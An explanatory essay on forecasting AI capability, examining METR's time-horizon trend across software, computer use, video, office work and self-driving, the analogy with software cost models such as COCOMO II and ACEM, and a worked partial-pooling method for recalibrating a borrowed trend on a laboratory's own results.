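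The method made growth on LiveCodeBench look too fast because success there falls much more sharply with task length than on METR's suite. METR calculates that the two would be equally steep only if hard LiveCodeBench problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the rule-of-thumb five times. That implies a steepness of about 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, so assuming 0.6 would make growth look about 2.3 times too fast.

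The method also gave faster growth on GPQA Diamond. METR attributes this to steepness being lower for the strongest models, but assuming too high a steepness for those models should make their horizons look shorter and growth look slower. The check's use of scores from a different source may better explain the faster growth.

### Different levels, often similar growth

In software, mathematics and science questions, METR found time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's own task suite was in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

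The growth rate of the software trend therefore roughly transferred to computer use, but its level did not. A forecaster could have corrected for the difference in level by shifting the software trend later. At four months per doubling, a 50-fold gap (5.6 doublings) corresponds to a delay of about 23 months, and gaps of 40-fold and 100-fold correspond to about 21 and 27 months. METR similarly describes computer use as about two years behind.

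These figures describe models available in March 2025. A horizon 50 times shorter than 100 minutes is two minutes, and if it had doubled every four months, it would have reached just over an hour by November 2026. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still cites the gap of 40 to 100 times, but the gap may have changed since METR measured it.

The similarity in growth is also uncertain, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to take the steepness from elsewhere. If the true steepness was 0.3, the horizon was doubling twice as fast as METR estimated.

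Inaccurate clicking may also have kept time horizons for computer use short. Of 550 failures examined in the OSWorld paper, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. If developers fixed this problem, computer use could catch up faster than the trend implies. But models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image, so clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

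The gap can be just as large for physical tasks. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the trend's main authors put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Its horizon on METR's original software tasks was almost 60 times as long.

Growth rates differ too, even among the domains that METR groups together. Time horizons that double every six months grow fourfold in a year, while those that double every two months grow 64-fold. If a forecaster assumed a doubling time of four months, the forecast after two years would be four times too high if the true figure was six months, and 64 times too low if it was two. Some of this spread is probably error, since METR warns that results for individual benchmarks are fairly noisy.

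Self-driving is the clearest exception to the pattern, but the comparison has problems. METR used data on how far Teslas travel between disengagements (moments when the driver has to take over) and converted the distance into time. If a disengagement is equally likely at every moment, the chance of avoiding one falls to 50% after 69% of the average time between them, so a car that averages 100 minutes has a horizon of 69 minutes.

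Drivers may use Tesla's system only where they expect it to work, which would make it look better than it is. METR also thinks Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The slow growth might therefore reflect Tesla's technology rather than driving in general.

Forecasts for a new domain depend heavily on which of these growth rates applies. Going from a one-minute horizon to a 40-hour work week takes 11.2 doublings, which would take less than four years at four months per doubling but almost 19 years at the rate of Tesla's self-driving. METR suggests that in domains where AI can now replace people only for seconds or minutes, it may be able to do so for days or weeks within five years. That could happen if those domains improve as fast as computer use, but Tesla's rate would be too slow.

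### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon is meaningful only if models are less likely to succeed on tasks that take people longer. METR left a benchmark out of its main comparison if more than half of the models had a steepness below 0.25. At that steepness, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%.

Video-MME failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths in these two groups are one minute and 45 minutes, the steepness is about 0.14. METR estimates that the model's score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

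These results do not show that the model can do 1,000-minute tasks. Because the curve is so flat, small changes in the score also produce large changes in the horizon. Raising the score from 67.4% to 72.4% would more than triple the horizon at a steepness of 0.14, but increase it by only about a third at 0.6.

A video's length is a poor measure of how long a question takes a person, partly because people can skip to the relevant part. METR therefore ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is needed to answer the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the uncertainty was large enough that it may have had no effect.

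METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. When a task requires a long chain of correct steps, each extra step gives an agent another chance to fail. But a question about a film may depend on the same few scenes whether the film lasts ten minutes or two hours.

The relation between task length and success rate can fail even within software. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices, which should be a reasonable guide to the hours an engineer would need. Yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to a job's price range, and METR's author still had no explanation in January 2026. For such a benchmark, METR recommends reporting the share of the money a model would have earned or its average score.

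On GPQA Diamond, the time humans needed to answer a question predicted how hard it was for a weak model, but barely did for a strong one. As models approached the top score, they did almost as well on questions that take humans a long time as on quick ones. A formula that fits a domain's early models can therefore fail to fit later ones.

The strongest evidence that the form does not hold generally comes from office and professional work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from the US Labor Department's database of occupations. People with experience of the work gave over 60,000 ratings of the responses. A response counted as successful if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

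Models succeeded 60% of the time, and longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. This is a steepness of 0.08 on METR's scale, about a third of the minimum METR considers necessary for a meaningful horizon.

The implied horizons are strange. The formula for all the models together predicts 50% success on tasks about 100 hours long, even though many of the models were small or old. But at an 80% success rate, even the best models of 2024 and 2025 had horizons of at most about five minutes.

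Mertens and colleagues found that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This doubling time is shorter than METR's mainly because their curve of success rate against task length is so flat. With METR's steepness of 0.6, the same improvement in success rates would give a doubling time of about 20 months. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose from about 60% to 70% on 1.5-hour tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

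They considered several reasons why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. When they fitted the same formula to METR's data, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, and leaving out METR's shortest tasks reduced this only to 0.99. Errors in the reported task lengths could explain the difference only if the lengths were typically wrong by a factor of 5.5. They prefer the explanation that METR's tasks usually have definite answers, whereas much real work does not.

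The survey's design may have contributed. Models had to answer in no more than 700 words, and workers judged the answers without using them, so they could have missed faults that would matter in a long project.

The steepness also varied between occupations, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relation doesn't carry over from one to another. They found no significant relation between task length and success in about half of the occupational groups, but some of these groups had few ratings, so a relation could have been missed. The comparison between computing and healthcare practice is more informative because each had over 5,000 ratings. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.29 in computing and 0.06 in healthcare, a difference of about two and a half standard errors.

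In contrast, the steepness barely changed between frontier models from 2023–2024 and those from 2025. The newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. A forecaster could therefore reuse the steepness for new models on the same kinds of work, but would have to estimate it again for other kinds of work.

### Messy work and judgement

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did much worse on the less structured, "messier" tasks in METR's original suite. Even the messier tasks are self-contained, whereas an employee often needs to know a company's history, ask colleagues what they meant or decide what the goal should be.

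Companies have begun to measure how well models do their employees' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect its research and where their performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If the two kinds of task were equally long, this difference would imply a 16-fold gap in time horizons at a steepness of 0.6, even though both kinds come from one company's research.

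A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On METR's November suite, recent models had a horizon of about a work week, 15 to 20 times as long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, performance on OpenAI's own work would be about 15 months behind performance on METR's suite.

The gap between benchmark-based and internally reported time horizons looks larger at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that benchmark-based estimates of the horizon at 80% success were 33 times those reported inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. For the best models in September 2026, Naam estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure.

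That internal figure must therefore be about 12 minutes. But the 26.7-hour estimate is probably too high, because Naam calculated it from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of METR's measurements. If METR's models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and their 80% horizon is still about a fifth of that, or eight hours, the gap would be about 40-fold instead of 133-fold.

In OpenAI's internal figures, the horizon at 50% success is about ten times the horizon at 80%, compared with five times on METR's suite. This also suggests a flatter curve, with a steepness of about 0.4, so a correction calculated at one success rate would be wrong at another.

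Naam addresses the objection that impossible tasks could produce the same effect. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to solve 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. A difference in growth rate is a more serious problem for forecasters than a difference in level, because they can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay. But the data cover only four months at one company, and employees may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between OpenAI's internal results and METR's.

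Some work is difficult to put on a time scale. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, and in another, models rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at rating the arguments.

The models still showed signs of progress. METR described recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that none of the designs was useful, so the models' current level is unclear. Two verbal ratings also can't show how fast the models are improving or whether progress is exponential. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain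 hard to establish.

### Do easily checked tasks improve faster?

A plausible reason AI might improve faster at software than at other work is that reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise successful attempts. If a program can do this, a developer can run millions of attempts at little cost. Training is much harder when only an expert can judge the attempt, or when nobody will know for a year whether it succeeded. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites Wei's 2025 "verifier's rule" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

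This would make benchmarks poor guides to other work, because a benchmark also needs an easy way to recognise success. METR's author points out that anything a program can grade can also be used for training. To fully avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to create tasks more realistic than those the laboratories use in training, which is difficult.

The acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics fits this argument. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, a setup that reinforcement learning had not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for that test, so it could have missed an acceleration.

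METR found that time horizons grew exponentially or faster in every domain it could measure, including computer use, where models started with much shorter horizons. This is the main argument against the view that progress depends on something peculiar to programming. If it did, horizons in other domains should have grown more slowly or stopped growing.

That reply is weaker than it sounds, because programs can score most of the tasks METR compared, including computer-use tasks. The study therefore had little chance to detect slower progress on work that is hard to check. Self-driving, the only domain where METR used data from everyday use instead of a benchmark, improved the slowest.

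*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's method. METR assumes a logistic curve, selects models likely to advance the frontier and tests them on tasks that developers are trying to improve at. These choices make a rising line likely, but they don't guarantee a constant rate, because the estimated horizons would stop growing if scores stopped improving.

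The ratings collected by Mertens and colleagues are a better test because most of the tasks they cover can't be checked automatically. Success rates rose on these tasks too, and by similar amounts in most groups of occupations. AI performance can therefore improve on work that is hard to check, even without the kind of training that has helped most with programming.

Success rates in the survey seem to have improved much more slowly than those on METR's tasks. With a steepness of 0.6 and a four-month doubling time, the log-odds of success on a METR task of fixed length rise by 1.8 a year, compared with about 0.36 in the survey. If a model succeeded half the time in both settings, a year's progress would raise its success rate to 86% on METR's tasks but only to 59% on the survey's.

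The difference in checking may not explain all of this fivefold gap. The models in the survey gave a single written answer, so they could not benefit from advances in using tools or correcting mistakes over many steps. Raters may also disagree about what is acceptable, which would limit the success rate of even an excellent model. Still, the gap is large and in the direction the verifier's rule predicts.

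The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate progress. According to METR's comparison, benchmark developers, including METR, mostly choose tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within one or two years. If they choose well, scores will rise quickly soon after publication. Developers are less likely to build a benchmark for a domain where they expect little improvement for a decade, so such a domain may never appear in a comparison like METR's.

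METR acknowledges this possibility and says it had too few domains with short horizons to know whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. Management and nursing, which it describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that are mostly missing from the benchmarks it studied.

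## Which lessons from software cost models apply to AI forecasts

The experience of cost estimation suggests a simple way to forecast AI in a new setting: borrow a curve from elsewhere, then correct its level with a few local results. For this to work, five things have to be true:

1. Both fields fit simple curves through past cases without measuring many of the important causes.
2. Those causes differ more between sources than within one source.
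3. A borrowed curve is therefore wrong mainly in its level.
4. A few local cases are enough to correct the level.
5. The correction stays accurate long enough to be useful.

No published work seems to compare software cost models with forecasts of AI capability, so this argument is an inference from two separate bodies of research. The nearest work, *Five Fatal Assumptions* (Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah, 2026), is about the cost of AI projects, not what AI models will be able to do. Drawing on earlier studies rather than a new experiment, it argues that teams misjudge the effort an AI project will take when they base their estimate on its resemblance to past work. For example, building a chatbot for a personnel department may teach a team little about the effort needed to build one for technical support, because the data are different.

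### How well the premises hold

The clearest lesson common to both fields is that a forecast can fail when a cause it doesn't measure changes. COCOMO II rates 22 attributes of a project but has no explicit factor for the type of application, while METR's trend has no input except the release date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) points out that time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. A line fitted to dates can't show how much of the growth in time horizons came from compute. This doesn't make the forecast wrong while compute keeps growing at the same rate, but if that growth slowed, the forecast could go wrong with no warning in the past data.

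Evidence from both software and AI also supports the idea that causes differ more between sources than within them. Maxwell and Forselius found that company and business sector mattered most for productivity, and Mayilvahanan's team found that changing the training text altered the relation between losses far more than changing model size did. But one company can contain several sources. Menzies and colleagues report that TRW's earlier cost model worked for only part of the company's business, and an AI laboratory may change its data and methods between model generations.

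Forecasters have to define a source by facts they know beforehand, such as the programming language or the training data. Defining it as any group of cases with similar causes would make the premise true by definition, so the premise wouldn't help them decide which data to borrow.

The claim that errors are mainly in the level is the weakest of the five. COCOMO's estimates for Kemerer's firm were all too high, but rescaling them would have brought only three of the 15 within 30% of the actual effort. *Meta-Scaling Laws* recovered an exponent well when predicting a scaling law for new data, and the remaining error was in the loss floor, which is part of the level. However, Choshen and colleagues found that the way loss depends on model size differs between families, and METR's estimated doubling times ranged from two to 20 months across kinds of work. The evidence from both fields suggests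 that level errors dominate only when the old and new cases are fairly similar.

A slope error also matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. Suppose a borrowed trend starts at twice the true horizon and doubles every four months, when the true doubling time is five months. The slope error takes 20 months to add another factor of two, so in a one-year forecast the error in the starting level is still larger.

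Local data often help in both fields. Calibration reduced the error in 32 of the 51 Air Force tests. A family constant cut the compute formula's benchmark error by two thirds, probably thanks to scores from smaller models in the same family. The time-horizon trend, like COCOMO II, has two general constants to adjust, but a single new model provides evidence about only one of them, the level.

The local cases should be different tasks, since repeated runs on one task add little. Nguyen and Fithian found that such runs all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. *Meta-Scaling Laws* adds that a forecaster may need new calibration runs on the new data when they are very different from the old. It also notes that a forecaster can't tell from an error in the loss floor which of two constants caused it.

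Corrections last longer in software cost models than in AI forecasts. COCOMO II's published constants still worked on projects finished up to ten years later, whereas Cotra considered her January 2026 forecast much too conservative within seven weeks. If a forecaster corrected the level perfectly but assumed a doubling time of seven months when the true one was four, the forecast would be half the true value after about nine months. A laboratory releasing a model every two months would produce only four or five in that time, and METR might not measure them all.

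A forecaster who waits for five releases, as a company might wait for five finished projects, may therefore end up with an outdated correction. Testing the current model on many local tasks makes more sense. Checking past forecasts also helps, but Malo and colleagues, who compare a trend fitted to earlier models with later results, point out that such a check can't validate the future path.

### Differences between projects and models

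Software projects are numerous and fairly separate. Boehm's group calibrated COCOMO II on 161 projects from 18 organisations, whereas Kwa's 2025 paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, evaluated 12 frontier models. Developers often build AI models from earlier ones, by reusing data, code and methods or by continuing to train an existing model.

Related models tend to deviate from a trend in the same direction. If the errors of 12 models had a correlation of 0.5, their average would be only about as precise as the average of two independent models, so confidence intervals that treat the models as independent will be too narrow. But relatedness can also help forecasters, because a developer's last model may be a good guide to its next one's capability level.

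AI models can also help to build their successors, which could turn a difference in level into a difference in slope. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses a common way to model this:

growth in capability per unit of time = k × capability^r

When r is 1, growth is exponential, and two labs that start at different levels stay in the same ratio. When r is above 1, the leader grows proportionally faster and the ratio widens, so a forecaster who corrected for the difference in level with a fixed multiplier would under-correct. Cost models have no such feedback, because one project's size doesn't determine how fast the next will grow.

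AI forecasters have one advantage over software cost estimators: they can test a model on hundreds of tasks in a few days and run an older model on the same tasks, whereas a company can't repeat a software project 20 times to see what it costs. Forecasters can therefore estimate the level of performance on those tasks precisely, even with a single model, but they still need models of different dates or sizes to estimate the slope.

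Effort and capability are also measured differently. An hour of work means much the same on every project if companies count hours alike, whereas a time horizon or benchmark score depends on the chosen tasks and how the tester runs the model. A local correction is therefore valid only for one set of tasks and one testing method. If either changes, someone has to test the same models under both the old and new setups, as METR did for its January 2026 suite.

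Another difference is that a cost model predicts individual projects, while a horizon trend follows the best AI model at each date. That record can rise just because more labs compete. Suppose that labs' horizons follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and typically differ from the average by a factor of two. With two labs, the longest horizon would be about 1.5 times the average, and with ten it would be about 2.9 times. Going from two labs to ten would therefore nearly double the record even if the typical lab did not improve.

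Following the record makes sense for predicting the frontier. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) does this deliberately, arguing that a compute-based forecast for one model family would be too low because it misses algorithmic advances made in other families. A forecaster interested in a particular laboratory has to adjust the record's trend to fit that laboratory, and the adjustment can change whenever a different laboratory takes the lead.

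Finally, a laboratory can train towards a benchmark, whereas practising on a cost model doesn't make a software project cheaper. A correction based on public benchmark scores may therefore fail on a company's own tasks. The local cases should come from the work the forecast covers, preferably from tasks the developer has never seen.

### Does capability have a scale?

Describing capability by its level and slope assumes that we can compare the sizes of differences in capability. Lewis (2026) denies this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that current measures give only a rough order. Someone who answers six mathematics questions out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but not 50% better. To find out whether AI progress is speeding up, we would need an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal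 amounts of improvement, just as equal differences in degrees Celsius represent equal changes in temperature.

A scale's zero and unit can be arbitrary without causing problems. For example, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on an estimated capability score, and changing the score's zero or unit doesn't affect the index. A nonlinear change to the scale is more serious, because it makes some differences larger relative to others.

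Researchers disagree about whether item response theory, the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoids this problem. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies item response theory scores as an interval scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites the opposing view that any transformation preserving the order of the scores gives an equally valid model.

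The spacing comes from the curve that converts scores into capability. On the index's standard S-curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis notes that Epoch also tried a straight line with flat ends, and that the two fitted the data equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation. The data therefore aren't enough to tell which spacing is right. He concedes that the choice has little effect on the broad picture, since the index correlates at 0.97 with the models' simple ranking.

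A time horizon depends on whose work is timed, although it seems a safer measure because minutes have a true zero. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks from maintaining METR's code, so switching from one group to the other would change a horizon by more than three doublings.

Lewis also found that a model's horizon roughly doubles with every additional six percentage points of METR's tasks it solves. He suggests that the trend may be exponential because people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. Treating minutes as amounts of capability would also imply, oddly, that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) was larger than all the progress in AI before it.

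The most troubling possibility for forecasters is that a change in slope comes from the tests. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite also joins very short software actions to longer tasks at about the point where progress appears to speed up. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, but it means the speed-ups in both measures around 2024 may not be independent evidence.

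Most forecasts don't need a scale of general capability. A company that wants to know whether a model will complete certain tasks can observe its success rate on them directly. The logarithm of task time is a good scale for this purpose if curves fitted on it predict results that were left out of the fit. A commenter on Lewis's essay says engineering works in much the same way, with people choosing measurements that predict the outcomes they need and checking that they still do. The commenter adds that even the temperature scale is partly a convention.

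Nguyen and Fithian's general ability scores explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons, which provides some support for this use of time horizons. A given gain in the logarithm of the horizon therefore raises the log-odds of success by about the same amount on every METR task. As Lewis would point out, this measures success on METR's tasks and not capability in general, but that is enough to forecast success on those tasks.

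Expressing a difference in level as a delay also avoids the problem, because a six-month delay is still six months on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. A difference that is constant as a ratio may not be constant on another scale. If two laboratories' horizons grow from one and two hours to eight and 16 hours, the ratio stays the same, but the gap grows from one hour to eight.

The delay can be constant even with the feedback that Ord describes. Two laboratories with the same k and r follow the same curve at different times, so the follower stays the same number of months behind while the ratio grows. Any rescaling of the scores also leaves a constant ratio of compute between two families unchanged. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* raises an objection similar to Lewis's and also accepts that ratios can cancel out doubtful units.

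The premise about level errors then becomes a claim that a borrowed curve's main error is predicting scores too early or too late. Researchers can test this without deciding how large any gain in capability really is. They need scores away from the floor and the ceiling, because a delay is hard to see near either one. If the delay keeps changing, the claim is false.

None of this justifies treating equal multiples of a horizon as equal progress, or extending the curve to much longer tasks without new evidence. Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason for difficulty to keep rising with task time as it has so far. Lewis would rather discuss concrete indicators, such as security incidents or economic effects, which have clearer units but are still risky to extrapolate. Another commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on trend, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about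 three years.

### A cost model for AI coding agents

Cost estimators now face the transfer problem with AI models themselves. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a model for the cost of software that AI agents write under human supervision. It adds the cost of running the AI model, the cost of human review and correction, and the cost of infrastructure. For each task, the first of these is:

AI cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × revision factor × context factor

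The revision factor accounts for rejected work. It is 1 + r × n, where r is the share of outputs that reviewers or automatic checks reject and n is the average number of extra attempts per rejection. If they reject 15% of outputs and each rejection takes 1.5 extra attempts on average, the factor is about 1.22. The context factor accounts for an agent rereading more earlier material as a project continues. It is 1 + α × i/N for the i-th of N tasks, so it rises steadily to 1 + α.

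In El-Ramly's example of a simple form field, the AI costs $0.38, and human review and correction cost $6.51. For a complex feature with little supervision, the figures are $35.48 and $117.50. He chose the inputs to illustrate the formula, so the results are not evidence about real costs.

ACEM's form is meant to apply to any agent, but its constants are specific to an agent, a model and a kind of work. El-Ramly gives no fixed values for them and says that a new model version or even new prompts may require recalibration. ACEM therefore needs local data more than COCOMO II, which comes with constants that a company can use immediately.

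The full version has 30 constants for token use, one for each of ten kinds of output at three levels of complexity. A company would need 90 pilot tasks to meet the recommended minimum of three per constant. It could combine categories to reduce the number of constants to as few as five to eight, but would lose some detail.

Three tasks may not be enough for a reliable average. El-Ramly cites research in which token use varied up to 30-fold between runs of the same task by the same model. If a single task typically differed from the average by a factor of two, an average of three tasks would still typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. He suggests companies using the same agent and model could share their constants, which would give newcomers a starting point.

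El-Ramly has not tested ACEM on real projects, so it is unknown whether ACEM predicts costs better than a simple regression, or whether a company can separate the cost of retries from the cost of growing context. He also leaves open how quickly the constants become outdated and whether they transfer between agents. He proposes collecting data on at least three agents or models and three kinds of application.

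One of his proposed tests, which bears directly on the argument from cost models, would check whether the ratios between constants transfer better than the token counts. Suppose a complex task took eight times as many tokens as a simple one, whichever agent did it. A company that changed agents could then keep the ratio and re-estimate only the overall level of token use, perhaps from a handful of tasks instead of 90.

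## Recalibrating an AI forecast on local data

An evaluator or government office forecasting one laboratory's models usually has a trend fitted to other developers' models and only a few results from the laboratory itself. A developer starting a new model family is in a similar position. The procedure below combines the trend with the local results. Its steps come from cost estimation and the AI studies described so far, and no published work seems to have tested all of them together.

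1. Measure the local models in the same way as the models behind the borrowed curve.
2. Check that the curve's form fits the local results.
3. Correct the level with a weighted average of local and borrowed evidence.
4. Keep the borrowed slope unless there is enough local data to estimate another.
5. Widen the forecast's interval to include the errors that the correction can't remove.
6. Test the procedure on cases left out of the fit.
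7. Choose a date, and a list of events, that will trigger a new fit.

### Matching the measurements

A gap between a local model and the borrowed trend may come from the model or from how it was tested. GPT-5's time horizon, for example, was 0.63 doublings longer on METR's January 2026 suite than on the original one. A forecaster who compared a result from one suite with a trend from the other would mistake this gap between suites for a difference between laboratories. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can refit the trend on the suite version they need.

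Differences in scaffolds are harder to remove. The best check is to run a few models from the borrowed trend, both weak and strong, in the local setup. If all their horizons are one doubling shorter than in the published data, the setup accounts for one doubling of the local gap. This comparison is more precise than the individual horizons. METR (2026) reports that error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models because the models' results are correlated.

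The forecaster also needs to record which model version each result comes from. Choshen and colleagues report a 40% difference in loss between two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, one released before its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code and one released after.

Compute accounting matters less if every count is wrong by the same factor. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* that the fitted constants absorb such a factor. In a law of the form loss = a / C^b, doubling every compute count multiplies the fitted a by 2^b and leaves b unchanged. A forecaster can therefore ignore the factor only if they re-estimate a instead of borrowing it. A factor that varies with model size also changes b, as happened when Kaplan's team left out the output layer's compute.

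### Checking the form

A simple way to check a borrowed time-horizon curve is to group the local tasks by length and compare the agent's success rates with the curve. Suppose the agent's horizon is one hour and the borrowed steepness is 0.6. The agent should then succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. If it succeeds on 60% and 40% instead, the local steepness is only about 0.2. With 20 separate tasks in each group, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, so 0.6 is unlikely to be right. The 50% horizon would still be one hour, but forecasts for any other success rate or task length would be wrong. The forecaster should then estimate the steepness locally or, if success hardly depends on length, forecast the success rate itself.

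Recalibrating a scaling law requires local runs at a range of sizes. Chen and colleagues report that adding each film's genre to a film recommendation model's training prompts made the model worse at a small training scale but better at full scale. Someone who had done only a single small run would have rejected a useful change.

A series of small runs showed the direction correctly. Across more than 40 changes to three families of recommendation models, Chen and colleagues found that the same functional form fitted after they re-estimated its constants. In four versions of one model, it explained 98.8% to 99.5% of the variation in loss. A good fit to small runs doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a large one, so the forecaster should also leave the largest local run out of the fit and try to predict it.

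### Correcting the level

A forecaster can treat the new model family as an average one, rely entirely on that family's results, or combine the two. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) calls these options complete pooling, no pooling and partial pooling. Partial pooling helps most when local data are scarce, as *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains.

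The right weight for the local data follows from two kinds of error. Let t be the typical spread between families, s the noise in a single model's result, and n the number of local models, with everything measured in doublings of the time horizon. The average of the local results has a variance of s²/n around the family's true gap from the trend. Across families, the true gaps have a variance of t² around zero. If the forecaster moves the forecast by a fraction w of the average local gap, the expected squared error is

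w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t²

The first term is the noise that the correction adds, and the second is the part of the true gap that it leaves out. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w × s²/n = (1 − w) × t², so the best weight is

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

COCOMO II uses the same weighting by precision to combine expert judgment with data. With no local models, w is zero and the forecaster uses the borrowed trend. As local models accumulate, w approaches 1.

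In an invented example, three models from a new family average two doublings below the pooled trend, and t and s are both one doubling. Then w = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, and the corrected gap is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 doublings. The family's forecast horizon is therefore 2^−1.5, or about 0.35, times the trend's, so a trend forecast of 40 hours becomes about 14. If the doubling time is four months, the family is six months behind the trend.

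The correction also reduces the uncertainty. The typical error in the level is one doubling for the borrowed trend, 0.58 doublings for the local average alone and 0.5 doublings for the two combined.

To estimate t, the forecaster can calculate each earlier family's average gap from the trend, take the variance of these averages, subtract s²/n, the part due to noise, and take the square root. With only a few earlier families the estimate will be rough, but the correction is not very sensitive to t. The corrected gap would be 0.9 doublings if the true t were half a doubling, and 1.8 if it were two.

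The borrowed METR trend follows the record-holders, so most model families are below it, and the correction should allow for this. If the average family is one doubling below the trend, the local results should be pulled towards a gap of one doubling instead of zero. The corrected gap in the example becomes 1 + 0.75 × (2 − 1), or 1.75 doublings.

The other mistake is to treat the three models' errors as independent when all three were scored on the same small local test. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the local average doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, the weight on that average falls to 0.6, and the corrected gap is 1.2 doublings.

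The same formula works for other curves if the forecaster chooses a suitable unit for the gap, such as log-odds for benchmark scores or the logarithm of compute for a scaling law.

### Why the slope should usually stay pooled

Suppose the laboratory in the example released its three models at months 0, 3 and 6. Their average date is month 3, and the squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which add up to 18. The standard error of a slope fitted to these models is

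s / √18 = 1 / 4.24 = 0.24 doublings a month

A doubling time of four months is a slope of 0.25 doublings a month, so the standard error is about as large as the slope. The 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.71, which includes both shrinking horizons and a doubling every six weeks. This interval assumes that the forecaster already knows s from other families. Estimating s from the same three models would make the interval more than six times as wide, because fitting a line to three points leaves only one independent piece of information about the noise.

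Partial pooling works for slopes too, with the slopes' own spread in place of t and the squared standard error in place of s²/n. If slopes typically differ between families by 0.05 doublings a month, the local slope should get the following weight:

| Models released every three months | Time covered | Standard error of local slope | Weight on local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 0.24 | 4% |
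| 5 | 12 months | 0.11 | 18% |
| 9 | 24 months | 0.04 | 57% |

If a local fit to three models showed horizons doubling every two months, it would change the estimated doubling time only from the pooled 4 months to 3.8. Slopes may vary more across different kinds of work, since METR found doubling times of two to six months in software, mathematics and science. But even if their typical spread were 0.1 doublings a month, a local slope fitted to three models would get a weight of only 15%. Two years of releases would be enough to estimate the local slope, though it may have changed in that time.

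A laboratory fitting a scaling law can estimate a local slope much sooner, because it can choose models of very different sizes instead of waiting for releases. But Chen and colleagues calculate that small runs at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale together need 55% of the full run's compute, if model size and data both shrink in proportion.

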